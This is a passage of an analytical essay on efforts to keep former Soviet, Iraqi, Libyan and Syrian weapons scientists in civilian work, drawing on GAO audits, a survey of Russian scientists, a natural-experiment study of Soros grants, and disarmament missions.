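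The figures came from an annual survey of participating American companies, and nobody checked the answers. One company official estimated his total by dividing his firm's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office. Another company claimed 250 jobs at two institutes, but when GAO visited one of them, production had not started and no scientist had moved into production work. A nuclear research institute near Moscow had supposedly gained 350 jobs. Its officials could account for no more than 160, mostly part-time, and did not know about jobs at partner institutes. The department later said it had confirmed the original number but did not give GAO the evidence.

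Some of the jobs existed only while the US government paid for them. The department counted 510 jobs at the Kurchatov Institute and other Russian institutes from a project on thorium reactor fuel. A separate department contract supported more than 400 of them, and by 2007 no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, and the people in them could also remain at a weapons institute. The department argued that this did not matter as long as a former weapons scientist was employed in civilian work. That is reasonable if the aim is to give scientists enough income to refuse foreign offers. But readers told that a programme has created a long-term private job for a weapons scientist will probably assume that he has left his old one.

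The Nuclear Cities Initiative had a similar aim and was also meant to help Russia shrink its weapons complex. It ended in September 2006, after its agreement with Russia expired without renewal. Weiner concludes that, overall, few American attempts to create jobs or convert institutes succeeded. She mainly blames the Defense, Energy and State Departments, each of which defined the task to suit its own interests, and believes the departments would have fallen short even with more money and full Russian cooperation. GAO's findings support part of this, since the Energy Department counted temporary contracts as long-term jobs and so had little reason to look for better ones. But the National Research Council had also described an economy with almost no customers for new technology, a problem that reorganisation in Washington would not have changed.

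### Unspent money and no end date

The Energy Department also had trouble spending its budget. In September 2007 the programme had about $30 million unspent, more than the $28 million that Congress had provided for that year. The unspent balance had been about $65 million at the start of the 2003 budget year, more than three times that year's appropriation.

Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes reported waiting between three months and a year for money they had earned, partly because a payment could pass through as many as seven offices before it reached a scientist's bank account. The department had introduced these checks to protect the funds. But the programme assumed that poverty might drive people to sell secrets, so a year's delay was a serious failure. The checks also failed to prevent payments to thousands of people with no declared weapons experience.

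Other delays came from the projects themselves. Russian customs officers rejected a wrongly labelled testing device, which delayed work on a low-cost artificial leg by nearly a year. A software project lost more than six months because key staff had left the Russian institute for better-paid jobs, which by then were moving some scientists into other work more effectively than the grants were.

A senior official of the Russian atomic energy agency told GAO that the programme was no longer relevant. At 14 of the 22 institutes, officials said they were receiving regular salaries and there was little danger of anyone moving to a country of concern. They had reason to present their institutes as sound, but they also had reason to protect their grants, which makes the admission more believable. The department replied that the recovery was uneven and that many institutes remained vulnerable.

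The Energy Department had no rule for deciding when to stop paying a scientist, an institute or a country. The State Department had one for the science centres, based on signs such as whether an institute paid salaries regularly and could attract other funds. The Energy Department was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help. The Energy Department's long-term target was to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015. It based this on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 experts were at risk, although by 2006 it accepted that the number was about 35,000.

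One institute in Kyiv came to depend on foreign grants. Staff from a large welding institute founded it in the early 1990s specifically to work with international organisations. By 2007 it received more than half its income from the IPP programme and nothing from the Ukrainian government, so closing the programme would have threatened its survival.

### What the department changed

The department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations. It promised to better document its checks on scientists' backgrounds, to define commercial success and to replace its measure of jobs, which it said came from a programme that had since closed. It was also introducing a new database and had begun requiring laboratories to justify any project that stalled for six to eight months. In July 2007 it had cancelled a $250,000 project on microorganisms after the project's Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor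 his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. An American laboratory official had been confident that the institute employed Soviet-era weapons scientists.

The department refused to reassess whether the programme should continue, because it had already reviewed its work with weapons scientists in 2004 and 2006. GAO answered that those reviews had covered several programmes together, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had since ended. The department also claimed to have cut its unspent balance by more than half in two years. GAO's figures show a smaller fall, from about $48 million to about $30 million.

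At a hearing in February 2008, members of Congress asked whether the money might be helping Iran, since some of the institutes were also supplying expertise for the Bushehr power station. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman said the programmes were not enhancing Iran's nuclear work and that scientists were paid only for delivering a product. When Dingell asked whether the funds went to the institutes' overheads or to particular contracts, Bodman said he did not know, according to Arnaudo. Congress had given the programme $31 million for that year, slightly more than the year before, and the administration requested $24 million for the next.

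### Who counts as a weapons scientist

Anyone seeking payment from an IPP project had to state whether they had weapons experience and in what field. The director of their institute certified the statement, and then the ministry in charge of the institute did too. The department described up to ten further stages of American review, but the reviewers had little independent information. The Russian government refused to provide scientists' résumés, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law prohibited them from asking about people's backgrounds. Staff at five laboratories had neither the time nor the means to check the statements, and thought the department was doing it. The department normally checked only the leading scientists and a few others. The ISTC relied on the institute's certificate. The Ukrainian centre did somewhat more, interviewing a sample of participants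 each year.

The categories were also broad. One ISTC code covered "basic knowledge" of nuclear weapons design, and another included people who made fuels or composite materials for missiles. The Energy Department accepted experience with technologies that might be useful in weapons of mass destruction. These categories identified a person's field but did little to show whether they could lead a weapons programme or had only made a replaceable part.

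Records could overstate or understate scientists' weapons experience. An institute that wanted a grant had a reason to exaggerate its staff's experience, while a scientist used to Soviet secrecy had a reason to conceal his. When military auditors found that 90 per cent of the people on a project to detect biological contamination lacked weapons experience, officials at the American laboratory in charge insisted that the participants were under instructions not to discuss it. GAO noted that nothing had stopped them from declaring it to the organisation that paid them. Two of the three payment organisations had no code for people without weapons experience, so someone who hid his experience could look the same in the records as someone who had none. This makes GAO's 54 per cent less certain, but the department had no better way of telling the two apart.

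A donor in this position could interview participants, as the Ukrainian centre did, and check each change of staff before paying. It could also concentrate on the institutes of greatest concern, as the department began to do in 2007, when it first systematically analysed the risk at each one. That would avoid funding institutes with no weapons history, though it would not reveal every scientist's past.

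### When a grant preserves the weapons institute

Even a correctly identified weapons scientist may still be working on weapons. After GAO's 1999 audit, Congress prohibited the IPP programme from paying people currently working on chemical or biological weapons or missiles to deliver them. As GAO summarises it, this part of the ban did not mention people designing nuclear warheads.

The effect of a grant therefore depends on what the institute does now. An applied physics institute in Nizhny Novgorod had worked on missile tracking and submarine detection for the Soviet military. Its defence orders fell to zero and its staff shrank from about 2,000 to 1,100, but it kept many of its top researchers and started several successful companies. Helping such an institute keep its staff supports civilian science. The laboratory at Arzamas-16 still employed about 24,000 people in 2007, and its main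 task was to keep Russia's nuclear weapons safe and reliable. Its five active IPP projects could also help it keep staff for weapons work.

The department said only one of the institutes GAO visited remained involved in weapons work. GAO replied that more than one had reported such work, and that many others did research with possible weapons uses. Some institutes did both civilian and weapons work. Yuzhnoye, a Ukrainian design office that had built Soviet ballistic missiles, stopped developing them after 1991 and began making combine harvesters and trolleys. From 1994 it also worked under contract to extend the service life of missiles Russia still deployed. In 2007 Yuzhnoye was a partner in a proposed IPP project, which could have helped it keep engineers whose skills Russia needed for those missiles.

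## Did grants keep scientists at home? A survey and a natural experiment

The GAO auditors could count the scientists who had received American money, but without a similar group who had received none, they could not tell whether the grants had changed anyone's plans. Academic researchers did make such comparisons. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked Russian scientists whether they would consider working in countries such as Iran. The economist Ina Ganguli compared the careers of scientists who had barely qualified for a $500 grant with those of scientists who had narrowly missed one.

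### Asking scientists whether they would go

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, the respondents came from 20 institutes. Half of them (about 301) had received Western grants, 12 per cent (about 72) had applied without success, and 38 per cent (about 229) had never applied. To Ball's knowledge, the survey was the first systematic comparison of participants in the American programmes with non-participants.

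Ball told her audience that 21 per cent of the scientists were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The share was 12 per cent among those with a Western grant and 25 per cent among the others. She concluded that "the programs work".

These percentages are slightly inconsistent. Since half the respondents had grants, the overall share should be 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 25 = 18.5 per cent, or about 111 people, whereas 21 per cent would be about 126. Rounding could explain only about one percentage point of the gap. The figure is one-fifth in the abstract of the 2005 article and roughly 20 per cent in the abstract of Ball and Gerber's conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005), so neither settles the matter. Ball may have adjusted the two groups' figures for differences such as age, or left out people who skipped a question. The main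 result probably holds, because the discrepancy is about 15 people and the difference between recipients and the rest is about 39.

If the 602 people had been a random sample of Russian scientists, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The real margin is probably wider, because the respondents came from only 20 institutes and colleagues often have the same worries about pay.

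The survey question also covered more than weapons work. It asked whether scientists would consider moving to one of the four countries to work in their own field, so a biologist who would teach in Damascus could give the same answer as one who would grow anthrax there.

### Why recipients might have answered differently anyway

Donors chose grantees for the quality of their proposals rather than at random, and a scientist with foreign colleagues and some English was probably better at writing one. Such a scientist could also hope for a job in Germany or the United States, and so had less reason to consider one in Tehran, with or without a grant.

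An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half the scientists have good Western contacts, and 8 per cent of them would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Half of all the scientists receive grants, and 80 per cent of the grants go to well-connected people, but the grants have no effect. The share of recipients who would consider moving is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 29, or about 12 per cent, and the share of non-recipients is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 29, or about 25 per cent. These match the percentages Ball reported, even though the grants in this example have no effect.

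Selection could also have hidden part of a real effect. If donors had found the scientists most tempted to leave, recipients would have started out more willing to go than non-recipients, and the grants would have had to close that gap before the survey could show recipients as less willing.

Comparing the recipients with the 72 people whose applications failed would be fairer, since both groups wanted a grant and knew how to apply. But the Wilson Center's summary combines these 72 with the people who never applied. Even a separate figure would be imprecise because the group is so small. If a quarter of them (18 people) were willing to go, the difference from the recipients could plausibly be anything from 2 to 24 percentage points. The failed applicants may also have been weaker scientists, which is presumably why some were rejected.

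Comparing Western grants with Russian ones gave Ball and Gerber better evidence. Scientists with a Western grant were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, and the conference paper reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness. Russian funders presumably also preferred capable scientists, so if ability alone explained the result, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern. That leaves something particular to the Western grants, such as larger sums or regular contact with foreign colleagues, or something particular to the people who won them, such as contacts they already had. The survey cannot separate these explanations because each scientist answered it only once. Asking the same people before and after they received a grant would have helped.

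### Saying and doing

A scientist who says he would consider a job in Syria would not necessarily take one. Most of those with Iranian offers reportedly refused them, so 21 per cent is almost certainly far above the share who would have gone. This overestimate matters less if the grants reduced willingness and departures by the same proportion, but nobody knows whether they did.

Some respondents may also have hidden their willingness to go, and grant recipients had more reason to do so. The US State Department paid for the survey through its science centre programme, to help evaluate its own grants. A scientist who depended on Western money, and who knew or guessed who was paying for the survey, might have thought it unwise to admit an interest in going to North Korea. If 20 per cent of recipients were really willing to go and two in five of them concealed it, the survey would record 12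 per cent, and concealment would account for more than half of the grants' apparent effect.

The funding also raises a concern. The State Department stood to gain from a favourable result, and Ball worked for a laboratory that took part in the Energy Department's programmes. In their conference paper, she and Gerber urged Western governments to keep paying until the scientists could find civilian, privately funded work. This doesn't mean they distorted the results. Some of what they reported was unfavourable to the programmes, including that a fifth of the scientists would consider going and that they had seen no earlier evidence that the programmes were effective. But an independent repeat of the survey would have been useful.

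Sixty-one per cent of respondents also agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. This was their opinion about Russian scientists in general, so it does not show how many respondents had changed their own work.

### Who was missing, and who was willing

The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey covered none of the laboratories that designed Russia's nuclear warheads. Some of the people there had been worse off than most scientists. A policy memo published by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, mentions reports of nuclear physicists going on hunger strike and looking for work as tram operators. Staff at the warhead laboratories also lived under tighter police control than the scientists in the survey. They might therefore have been more willing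 to leave than the survey suggests but less able to, so the 21 per cent figure is not much use for estimating how many would have gone.

The participants worked in fields that could be relevant to weapons, and some had done weapons research, so the abstract of the 2005 article oversimplifies by calling them weapons scientists. Ball reported that those who had done weapons research were neither more nor less likely than the others to consider moving to one of the four countries. This gives mild support for applying the results to weapons scientists outside the nuclear ministry.

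Age mattered more. Older scientists were less willing to go, as were women and people living in or near Moscow. A later article on the same 602 people, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, finds that most scientists had come to view the new grant-based system positively, and that younger ones were more likely to hold individualistic views about a scientist's duty to society. Most respondents did feel responsible for how others used their work, and a majority favoured limits on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad.

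The scientists with experience of Soviet weapons work were growing older, and older scientists were the least inclined to leave. Younger scientists were more willing to go but had less weapons knowledge to sell. As far as weapons knowledge goes, GAO was right to question grants to people too young to have done Soviet weapons work. But the survey suggests that a donor who wanted to persuade as many scientists as possible to stay would have found more to persuade among the young.

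### A grant with a simple rule

The $500 grants came from the International Science Foundation, which George Soros announced on 9 December 1992 with $100 million for two years. He called it a "Noah's ark" for the best scientists, according to Physics Today. He hoped to save basic research and to limit the loss of talent abroad. Soros treated the foundation as a stopgap until other donors took over. Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* reports that he cut it back after about three years, although they had not done so.

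The foundation's emergency grants interest economists because of how it chose recipients. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011), a draft of an article she published six years later, describes the procedure. The foundation wanted to pay people within months, which left no time for expert panels to read proposals. It gave $500 to any applicant with at least three publications since 1988 in international journals or in about a hundred approved Soviet ones. Applicants also had to sign a statement that they meant to spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Nobody checked afterwards how they spent their time.

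The sum was about a year's pay for a scientist in 1993. The average wage in Russia was about $26 a month, and some scientists Ganguli interviewed remembered earning $7. Many said they had used the money to live on.

Grants are usually hard to evaluate because committees give them to the people who would have done best anyway. Here, a scientist who narrowly missed the rule's cutoff may have been nearly as good as one who just met it. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which a rule or event separates similar people almost at random.

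### How the comparison works

Regression discontinuity is a method for measuring the effect of something people get by passing a threshold, such as a grant. The researcher fits one line to the outcomes of people below the threshold and another to those of people above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. If nothing else changes abruptly there, the grant must have caused the gap.

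Comparing scientists who had three qualifying publications with those who had two would overstate the effect of the Soros grants, because productive people tend to stay productive. In an invented example, scientists with no qualifying publications go on to publish an average of 0.4 papers over the next few years, those with one publish 0.8, those with two publish 1.4, and those with three publish 2.4. Those with three publish 1.0 more papers than those with two, but part of that difference would have existed without a grant.

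The grant's share of the increase depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. Going from one publication to two adds 0.6 later papers. If going from two to three would also have added 0.6, the grant is responsible for the remaining 0.4. But the increases are growing, from 0.4 to 0.6, and if the next would have been 0.8, the grant added only 0.2. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because publications are counted in whole numbers and there are no scientists between two and three to compare.

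Ganguli avoided this problem by comparing scientists whose papers had different dates. In her example, two physicists in Moscow each published two articles in 1992. One had also published an article in 1988, and the other in 1987. Both had written three papers, but only the physicist with the 1988 paper had three within the foundation's period, so only she qualified for a grant. Neither could have timed their papers to qualify, since Soros did not announce the foundation until the end of 1992.

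There is a further complication. Some eligible scientists never applied, and because the original applications no longer exist, Ganguli had to reconstruct each person's eligibility from a publication database and match names that can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. In her data, 26 per cent of the scientists just above the cutoff received the grant, as did 11 per cent of those just below it. Passing the cutoff therefore raised the chance of a grant by about 15 percentage points instead of 100. Economists call this a fuzzy design, and they correct for it by dividing one jump by another:

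effect of the grant = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (G₁ − G₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average outcomes just above and just below the cutoff, and G₁ and G₀ are the shares of people who received the grant. Between 1994 and 1997, scientists whose first qualifying paper dated from 1988 published 1.974 papers on average, and those whose first dated from 1987 published 1.653, a difference of 0.321. If the grants caused this difference, dividing it by the unrounded difference in grant shares, 0.148, gives about 2.2 extra papers for each scientist who received a grant because of the cutoff.

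Ganguli's own estimate is slightly lower, at 1.9 papers. She used 2,602 scientists whose first qualifying papers appeared between 1983 and 1991, which let her account for trends on each side of the cutoff. She also adjusted for career length.

The method assumes that the cutoff affected later careers only through the grant. The 386 scientists just below it and the 543 just above it had similar publication records and started publishing at about the same time. The only clear difference was that 71 per cent of those above it came from Russia, against 64 per cent of those below. As a check, Ganguli repeated the analysis for scientists with three or four papers, all of whom were eligible, and found no jump in grants or later publications. She also found no effect when she analysed the data as if the foundation had applied its rule ten years earlier.

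Dates are a finer measure than paper counts, but they are still coarse. The years 1983 to 1991 give only nine points for drawing the lines, and an article from January 1988 counts as a whole year later than one from December 1987.

### What the $500 did

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version, reports in its abstract that the foundation paid more than 28,000 scientists. It also reports that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, led scientists to stay in science and had long-lasting effects. The detailed figures here come from the 2011 draft, and the later article may have revised them. The ranges in the table are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the draft's standard errors.

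| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of the grant | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | −0.2 to +6.1 |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points | −17 to +33 points |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +1 to +80 points |
| Moved abroad after 1993 (if still publishing) | 10% | −12 points | −28 to +4 points |

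The result for papers in the first four years is the most secure, and a second method supports it. Ganguli followed the 929 scientists closest to the cutoff from year to year and found that, after 1993, the eligible ones published about 20 per cent more than the ineligible ones. That figure includes the many eligible scientists who never received a grant. Dividing it by 0.148, as before, gives an increase of about 135 per cent among those who received a grant because of the cutoff, again more than doubling their output. However, the 20 per cent figure is only weakly significant by itself.

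By Ganguli's rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. Surprisingly, one payment in 1993 still mattered around 2000. She suggests that it may have helped scientists keep up with their field through the worst years, or given them a reputation that helped them win other grants. If recipients did win more grants later, some of the effect came from that later money, and a donor who paid $500 and then stopped might achieve less.

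The evidence on leaving science is less precise. Ganguli counted a scientist as still in science if he published at least one article in the period. The overall effect of the grants is small and uncertain for 1994 to 1997, when the crisis was worst, and becomes large only later.

The draft suggests that the grant's effect differed between Moscow and everywhere else, which the average does not show. Outside Moscow, the grant raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1994 to 1997 by an estimated 38 percentage points. In Moscow, Ganguli found no reliable effect. Scientists there had better-paid alternatives and other sources of grants, and $500 bought less. This fits the earlier model of a scientist's choice.

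Emigration shows the opposite pattern. The grant reduced the share of scientists who moved abroad by an estimated 32 percentage points in Moscow, but made no clear difference elsewhere. Ganguli argues that more scientists would have left Moscow without grants because the embassies and main international airport there made leaving easier.

The size of that estimate is hard to believe. Only 10 per cent of the publishing scientists just below the cutoff moved abroad, and about two fifths of that group lived in Moscow. Even if every emigrant had come from Moscow, only about 25 per cent of the scientists there would have left, so grants could not have cut the share by 32 points. The estimate could be right only if the scientists who got a grant because of the cutoff would otherwise have been much more likely to emigrate than their colleagues. More likely, dividing by a small jump in grants magnified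 noise. When Ganguli compared eligible and ineligible scientists directly, she found no significant difference in emigration, in Moscow or elsewhere. The abstract of the 2017 article does not mention emigration. The draft therefore offers some evidence that small grants can keep people from leaving, but that evidence is much weaker than the evidence that they kept people publishing.

### Cash for one person, money for a team

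The foundation gave a further $1,000 each to about 2,000 of the most successful applicants, ranked by the standing of the journals in which they had published. Each scientist had to divide this money among up to four other members of their research team, who could not be their superiors or close relatives.

Ganguli could not use the cutoff here because the original scores had not survived and too few people were close to it. Instead she matched 1,027 team leaders with 1,027 scientists who had received only the individual grant and resembled them in field, career length and earlier publications. After 1993 the team leaders published about 9 per cent more than their matches. Among those who went on publishing, 21 per cent of the team leaders emigrated, compared with 15.5 per cent of their matches.

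So the individual grant may have reduced emigration while the team grant increased it. Either grant could have had either effect. A scientist who cannot feed his family may have to emigrate to remain a scientist, and $500 in cash solves that problem for a year. But it also pays for a visa and an airline ticket that he could not afford without savings. Money for a team makes a laboratory at home more productive, which is a reason to stay. But it also keeps the team's leader publishing and gives him time to attend conferences abroad, where he may meet a future employer. In the earlier model, money for his team can raise both the foreign offer and the value of staying.

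Ganguli initially expected cash for individuals to encourage emigration and team grants to discourage it, but her estimates suggest the opposite for both. Her explanation is that a team grant helped its leader continue his career until he could emigrate. This is sensible, but she proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it directly. The records do not list the team members, so she studied 456 young co-authors who might have been among them. Those whose leader had a team grant were 12 percentage points more likely to publish in 1994 to 1997, but the difference had disappeared by 1998 to 2002.

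The team leaders might have left more often than their matches even without the extra $1,000, which would explain some of the emigration. The foundation had chosen them for their journal scores, which were somewhat higher than their matches' scores. Ganguli (2012) reports in *Immigration & Ideas*, a separate paper on migrants to the United States, that emigrants tended to come from the most productive scientists.

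The two kinds of grant also went to different people. The estimates for individual grants apply to scientists who had just reached three papers in the period, while the team leaders were among the best in the country and could expect offers from abroad. The pattern might have been reversed if the team leaders had received cash and the other scientists had received team money. To find out whether the form of the grant matters, a donor would have to offer both forms to similar scientists, preferably assigning them at random.

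### What neither study observed

Together, the two studies make it more plausible that foreign money tied scientists to civilian research at home. Ganguli has the better comparison, and it shows that a small payment at the worst moment changed what people did for years. Ball and Gerber asked about the countries that worried donors, but selection could explain the difference they found. Ganguli dates their survey to 2002 and 2003, about a decade after the collapse, so it is weak evidence about the years when scientists were poorest.

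Neither study includes an observed case of a scientist doing weapons work for another state. Ganguli's data classify scientists as emigrants if they published an article with a foreign address. A physicist who joined a secret programme in Iran would probably publish nothing, so he would appear to have left science, just like one who had quit to open a shop. A scientist who stayed at his institute, published a paper a year and sold designs by e-mail would count as a success. Most weapons designers were probably never in the data, because they could not publish their work and so could not qualify for a grant.

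The address method also misses many ordinary emigrants. Ganguli found 809 publishing scientists who moved from Russia to the United States between 1992 and 2002. Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge*, cites American census estimates suggesting that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved there in the 1990s. The census covers a wider group, including engineers who never published, but the difference shows how many emigrants a publication database can miss.

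Emigration is a poor measure of danger. Many of the scientists who left went to the United States, Israel or Western Europe. A team leader's move to an American university was a loss for a donor who wanted to preserve Russian science, but for one who only wanted to keep him out of a foreign weapons programme, it may have worked as well as a grant, at lower cost. Leaving science is a poor measure too. A weapons physicist who became a banker in Moscow had moved to civilian work without a grant, and a grant that kept him in physics would also have maintained his skills.

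Better data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the event donors feared was so rare. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 unfunded scientists would join a foreign weapons programme, and a grant halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect, a researcher would need about 94,000 scientists with grants and 94,000 without. Even GAO's highest estimate of the number of senior weapons scientists without full-time work is smaller than either group.

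Because transfers are so rare, it would be more practical to start from the known cases. An investigator with access to intelligence files could list the scientists who had worked for foreign weapons programmes and check each name against the lists of grants. Suppose the list has 20 names, and half of all comparable scientists had grants. If the grants made no difference, about 10 of the 20 should have had one, and finding only 4 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The investigator would still have to check whether donors had avoided the riskiest people, but he would at least be counting the transfers that the programmes existed to prevent.

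## Programmes after war and regime change: Iraq, Libya and Syria

Russia was short of money in the 1990s, but it kept its ministries, laboratories and staff lists. When donors worked in Iraq, Libya and Syria, the government had collapsed, was fighting for survival or had only just taken power. Five questions help to compare these cases: who governed, who consented to the work, whether anyone had a reliable inventory, whether the sites and people were safe, and how long the money lasted.

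### Germany in 1945

After Germany's surrender in 1945, the victors did nearly the opposite of what donors later did in Russia. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took supreme authority over the country, so there was no German government to give or refuse consent. They then competed for its specialists. The United States brought about 1,600 to America under the Paperclip programme, mostly on contracts. In October 1946, Soviet troops forced more than 2,000 onto trains heading east, many with their families. Britain held ten German nuclear scientists in a country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations.

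Inside Germany, the occupiers restricted research instead of funding it. A law of April 1946 banned applied nuclear physics and other fields of military value.

Removal avoids some problems of the later grant programmes. An employer who sees a rocket engineer every day knows how he spends his time, and doesn't need a foreign ministry's permission to visit his laboratory. But the German specialists who were removed went on to work on missiles for both sides of the Cold War. Removal also misses some experts, and in the early 1960s Egypt hired German rocket engineers whom no victor had kept.

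### Iraq: a programme without a working state

The American-led coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 had similar power over the country, but it planned to keep most weapons specialists there and give them civilian work. That April, looters got into Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, before American troops had secured it. They emptied drums of uranium compounds, and nearby villagers used some of the drums to store water. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned in June, they used the inventory from their earlier inspections to establish that most of the uranium was still there.

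Nobody had such an inventory for munitions. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, found the stock of conventional munitions too large to examine in full. It inspected the sites most likely to have held chemical weapons and found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. The group also spent several months investigating whether Iraq had moved weapons material to Syria before the war, but worsening security limited the inquiry and then ended it before it reached a conclusion.

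If the stockpile was gone, most of the remaining danger lay in what people knew. Jonathan Tucker, who had earlier studied the emigration of Soviet biologists, estimated that Iraq had trained more than a thousand PhDs to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (Jaffe, *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*). Some of this knowledge was probably stale by 2003, when a chemist who had last made nerve agent in 1991 would have been twelve years out of practice.

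The occupiers treated these people inconsistently. In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, which then governed Iraq, barred senior members of the Ba'ath party from public employment. Party membership had helped people to reach senior posts under Saddam Hussein, so the order also removed experienced scientists and managers. American forces detained other scientists for questioning. The Washington Times (2003) reported that eight were still in custody that December, while Jaffe put the number at five.

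By then the US State Department had announced its programme. An office in Baghdad was to open in about two months and spend $2 million over its first six months on finding projects for unemployed specialists. One early idea was a desalination plant. Up to $20 million would follow for reconstruction work that employed the specialists. The department's spokesman thought that "hundreds" of Iraqis might be eligible, while other estimates ran into the thousands.

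The office was due to open about ten months after Baghdad fell, sooner than the ISTC in Russia, which opened more than two years after the Soviet collapse. But most Russian physicists had stayed at institutes where donors could find them, while many Iraqi specialists had lost their institutes.

The sums announced also differed widely. Jaffe gives at least $22 million, which matches the State Department's two phases. NTI reports that by April 2004 the Coalition Provisional Authority had proposed a larger effort to retain and redirect weapons staff, with a projected budget of $102 million to $113.4 million for 2003 to 2006. The State Department had pledged about $2 million towards the Baghdad centre, the Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry. NTI struggled to establish how much money was actually spent on keeping and employing Iraqi scientists. Without that figure, or a reliable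 count of those employed, no one can say what a job cost or whether the programme stopped anyone from leaving.

It probably achieved little. A Russian who declared his weapons experience to the ISTC could get a grant, but an Iraqi who declared his was identifying himself to an authority that had dismissed party members and imprisoned some of his colleagues. Over the next few years, gunmen murdered many Iraqi academics and other professionals, and many more fled.

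A few hundred dollars a month could not compensate scientists who expected to be shot if they stayed. Leaving for Jordan was often the sensible choice, and it did not mean that a foreign weapons programme had recruited them. A donor that mainly feared such recruitment might have done better to help threatened scientists resettle somewhere safe, even though this would have defeated the aim of keeping them in Iraq.

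### Libya: one bargain and two governments

In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Qaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had bought much of the nuclear equipment from A. Q. Khan's network but had not got far with it. In January 2004 the United States flew centrifuge parts, missile components and documents to Tennessee. Later shipments took most of the rest. As with Kazakhstan's uranium, removing the material meant that nobody had to guard it in the country it came from.

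The United States and Britain also supported civilian projects for former weapons staff in Libya. These were easier to arrange than in Iraq, because Libya's institutes were still open and its government still paid salaries. Libya had few specialists and had relied heavily on imported parts, so its specialists probably had less knowledge to sell than Russia's did.

The chemical weapons took much longer to eliminate. Libya destroyed its empty chemical bombs quickly, but it had destroyed only about half of its mustard agent by February 2011, when the uprising against Qaddafi began. The destruction equipment had broken down earlier that month, and international inspectors left. After Qaddafi's fall, the new authorities reported mustard-filled artillery shells and other items that he had hidden from inspectors. They finished destroying the mustard agent in early 2014 with American and German help.

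Libya then entered another civil war with about 500 tons of chemicals for making weapons still in the country. By 2016 the donors no longer expected a Libyan government to guard the chemicals until they could be destroyed on site. A Danish ship took them away that year, and a German plant had destroyed them by early 2018. The Congressional Research Service cites Libya as an example of American help in dealing with dangerous weapons during civil strife or the collapse of a regime.

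Qaddafi's nuclear equipment was gone by 2011, so nobody could loot it. But the mustard agent was still there because the disarmament work was slow. Nobody outside the regime knew how much there was, since its declaration was incomplete. Donors have less reason to hurry when they expect a government to last, as they wrongly did in Libya.

The war also weakened the argument that a state gains by disarming. Western aircraft helped to overthrow Qaddafi less than eight years after his agreement with Washington and London. Libya's unfinished nuclear programme probably would not have protected him, but another ruler may still conclude that accepting help with disarmament would not ensure his own survival.

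### Syria: destroying what the government admitted to

In September 2013, during Syria's civil war, Bashar al-Assad agreed under threat of force to give up the country's chemical weapons with foreign assistance. A few weeks earlier, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes (Infobae, *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad*, 2026), and Russia joined it in pressing Assad to surrender the stock.

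The United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons, ran a joint mission to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons from October 2013 to September 2014 (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Building a destruction plant in a war zone would have been slow and dangerous, so the Syrian army escorted the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and foreign ships took them out of the country. The United States neutralised about 600 tons on a specially equipped ship, and plants in other countries destroyed the rest. Donors paid more than €48 million into the OPCW's fund for the destruction.

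This effort was very successful at destroying what Syria had declared. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities. But the effort did not eliminate the whole programme, because Assad had kept part of it out of the declaration. Inspectors recorded 26 issues from 2014 onwards and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

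Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the places where it had made and stored the weapons for three attacks in March 2017, along with all the chemical weapons it still possessed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights in the organisation.

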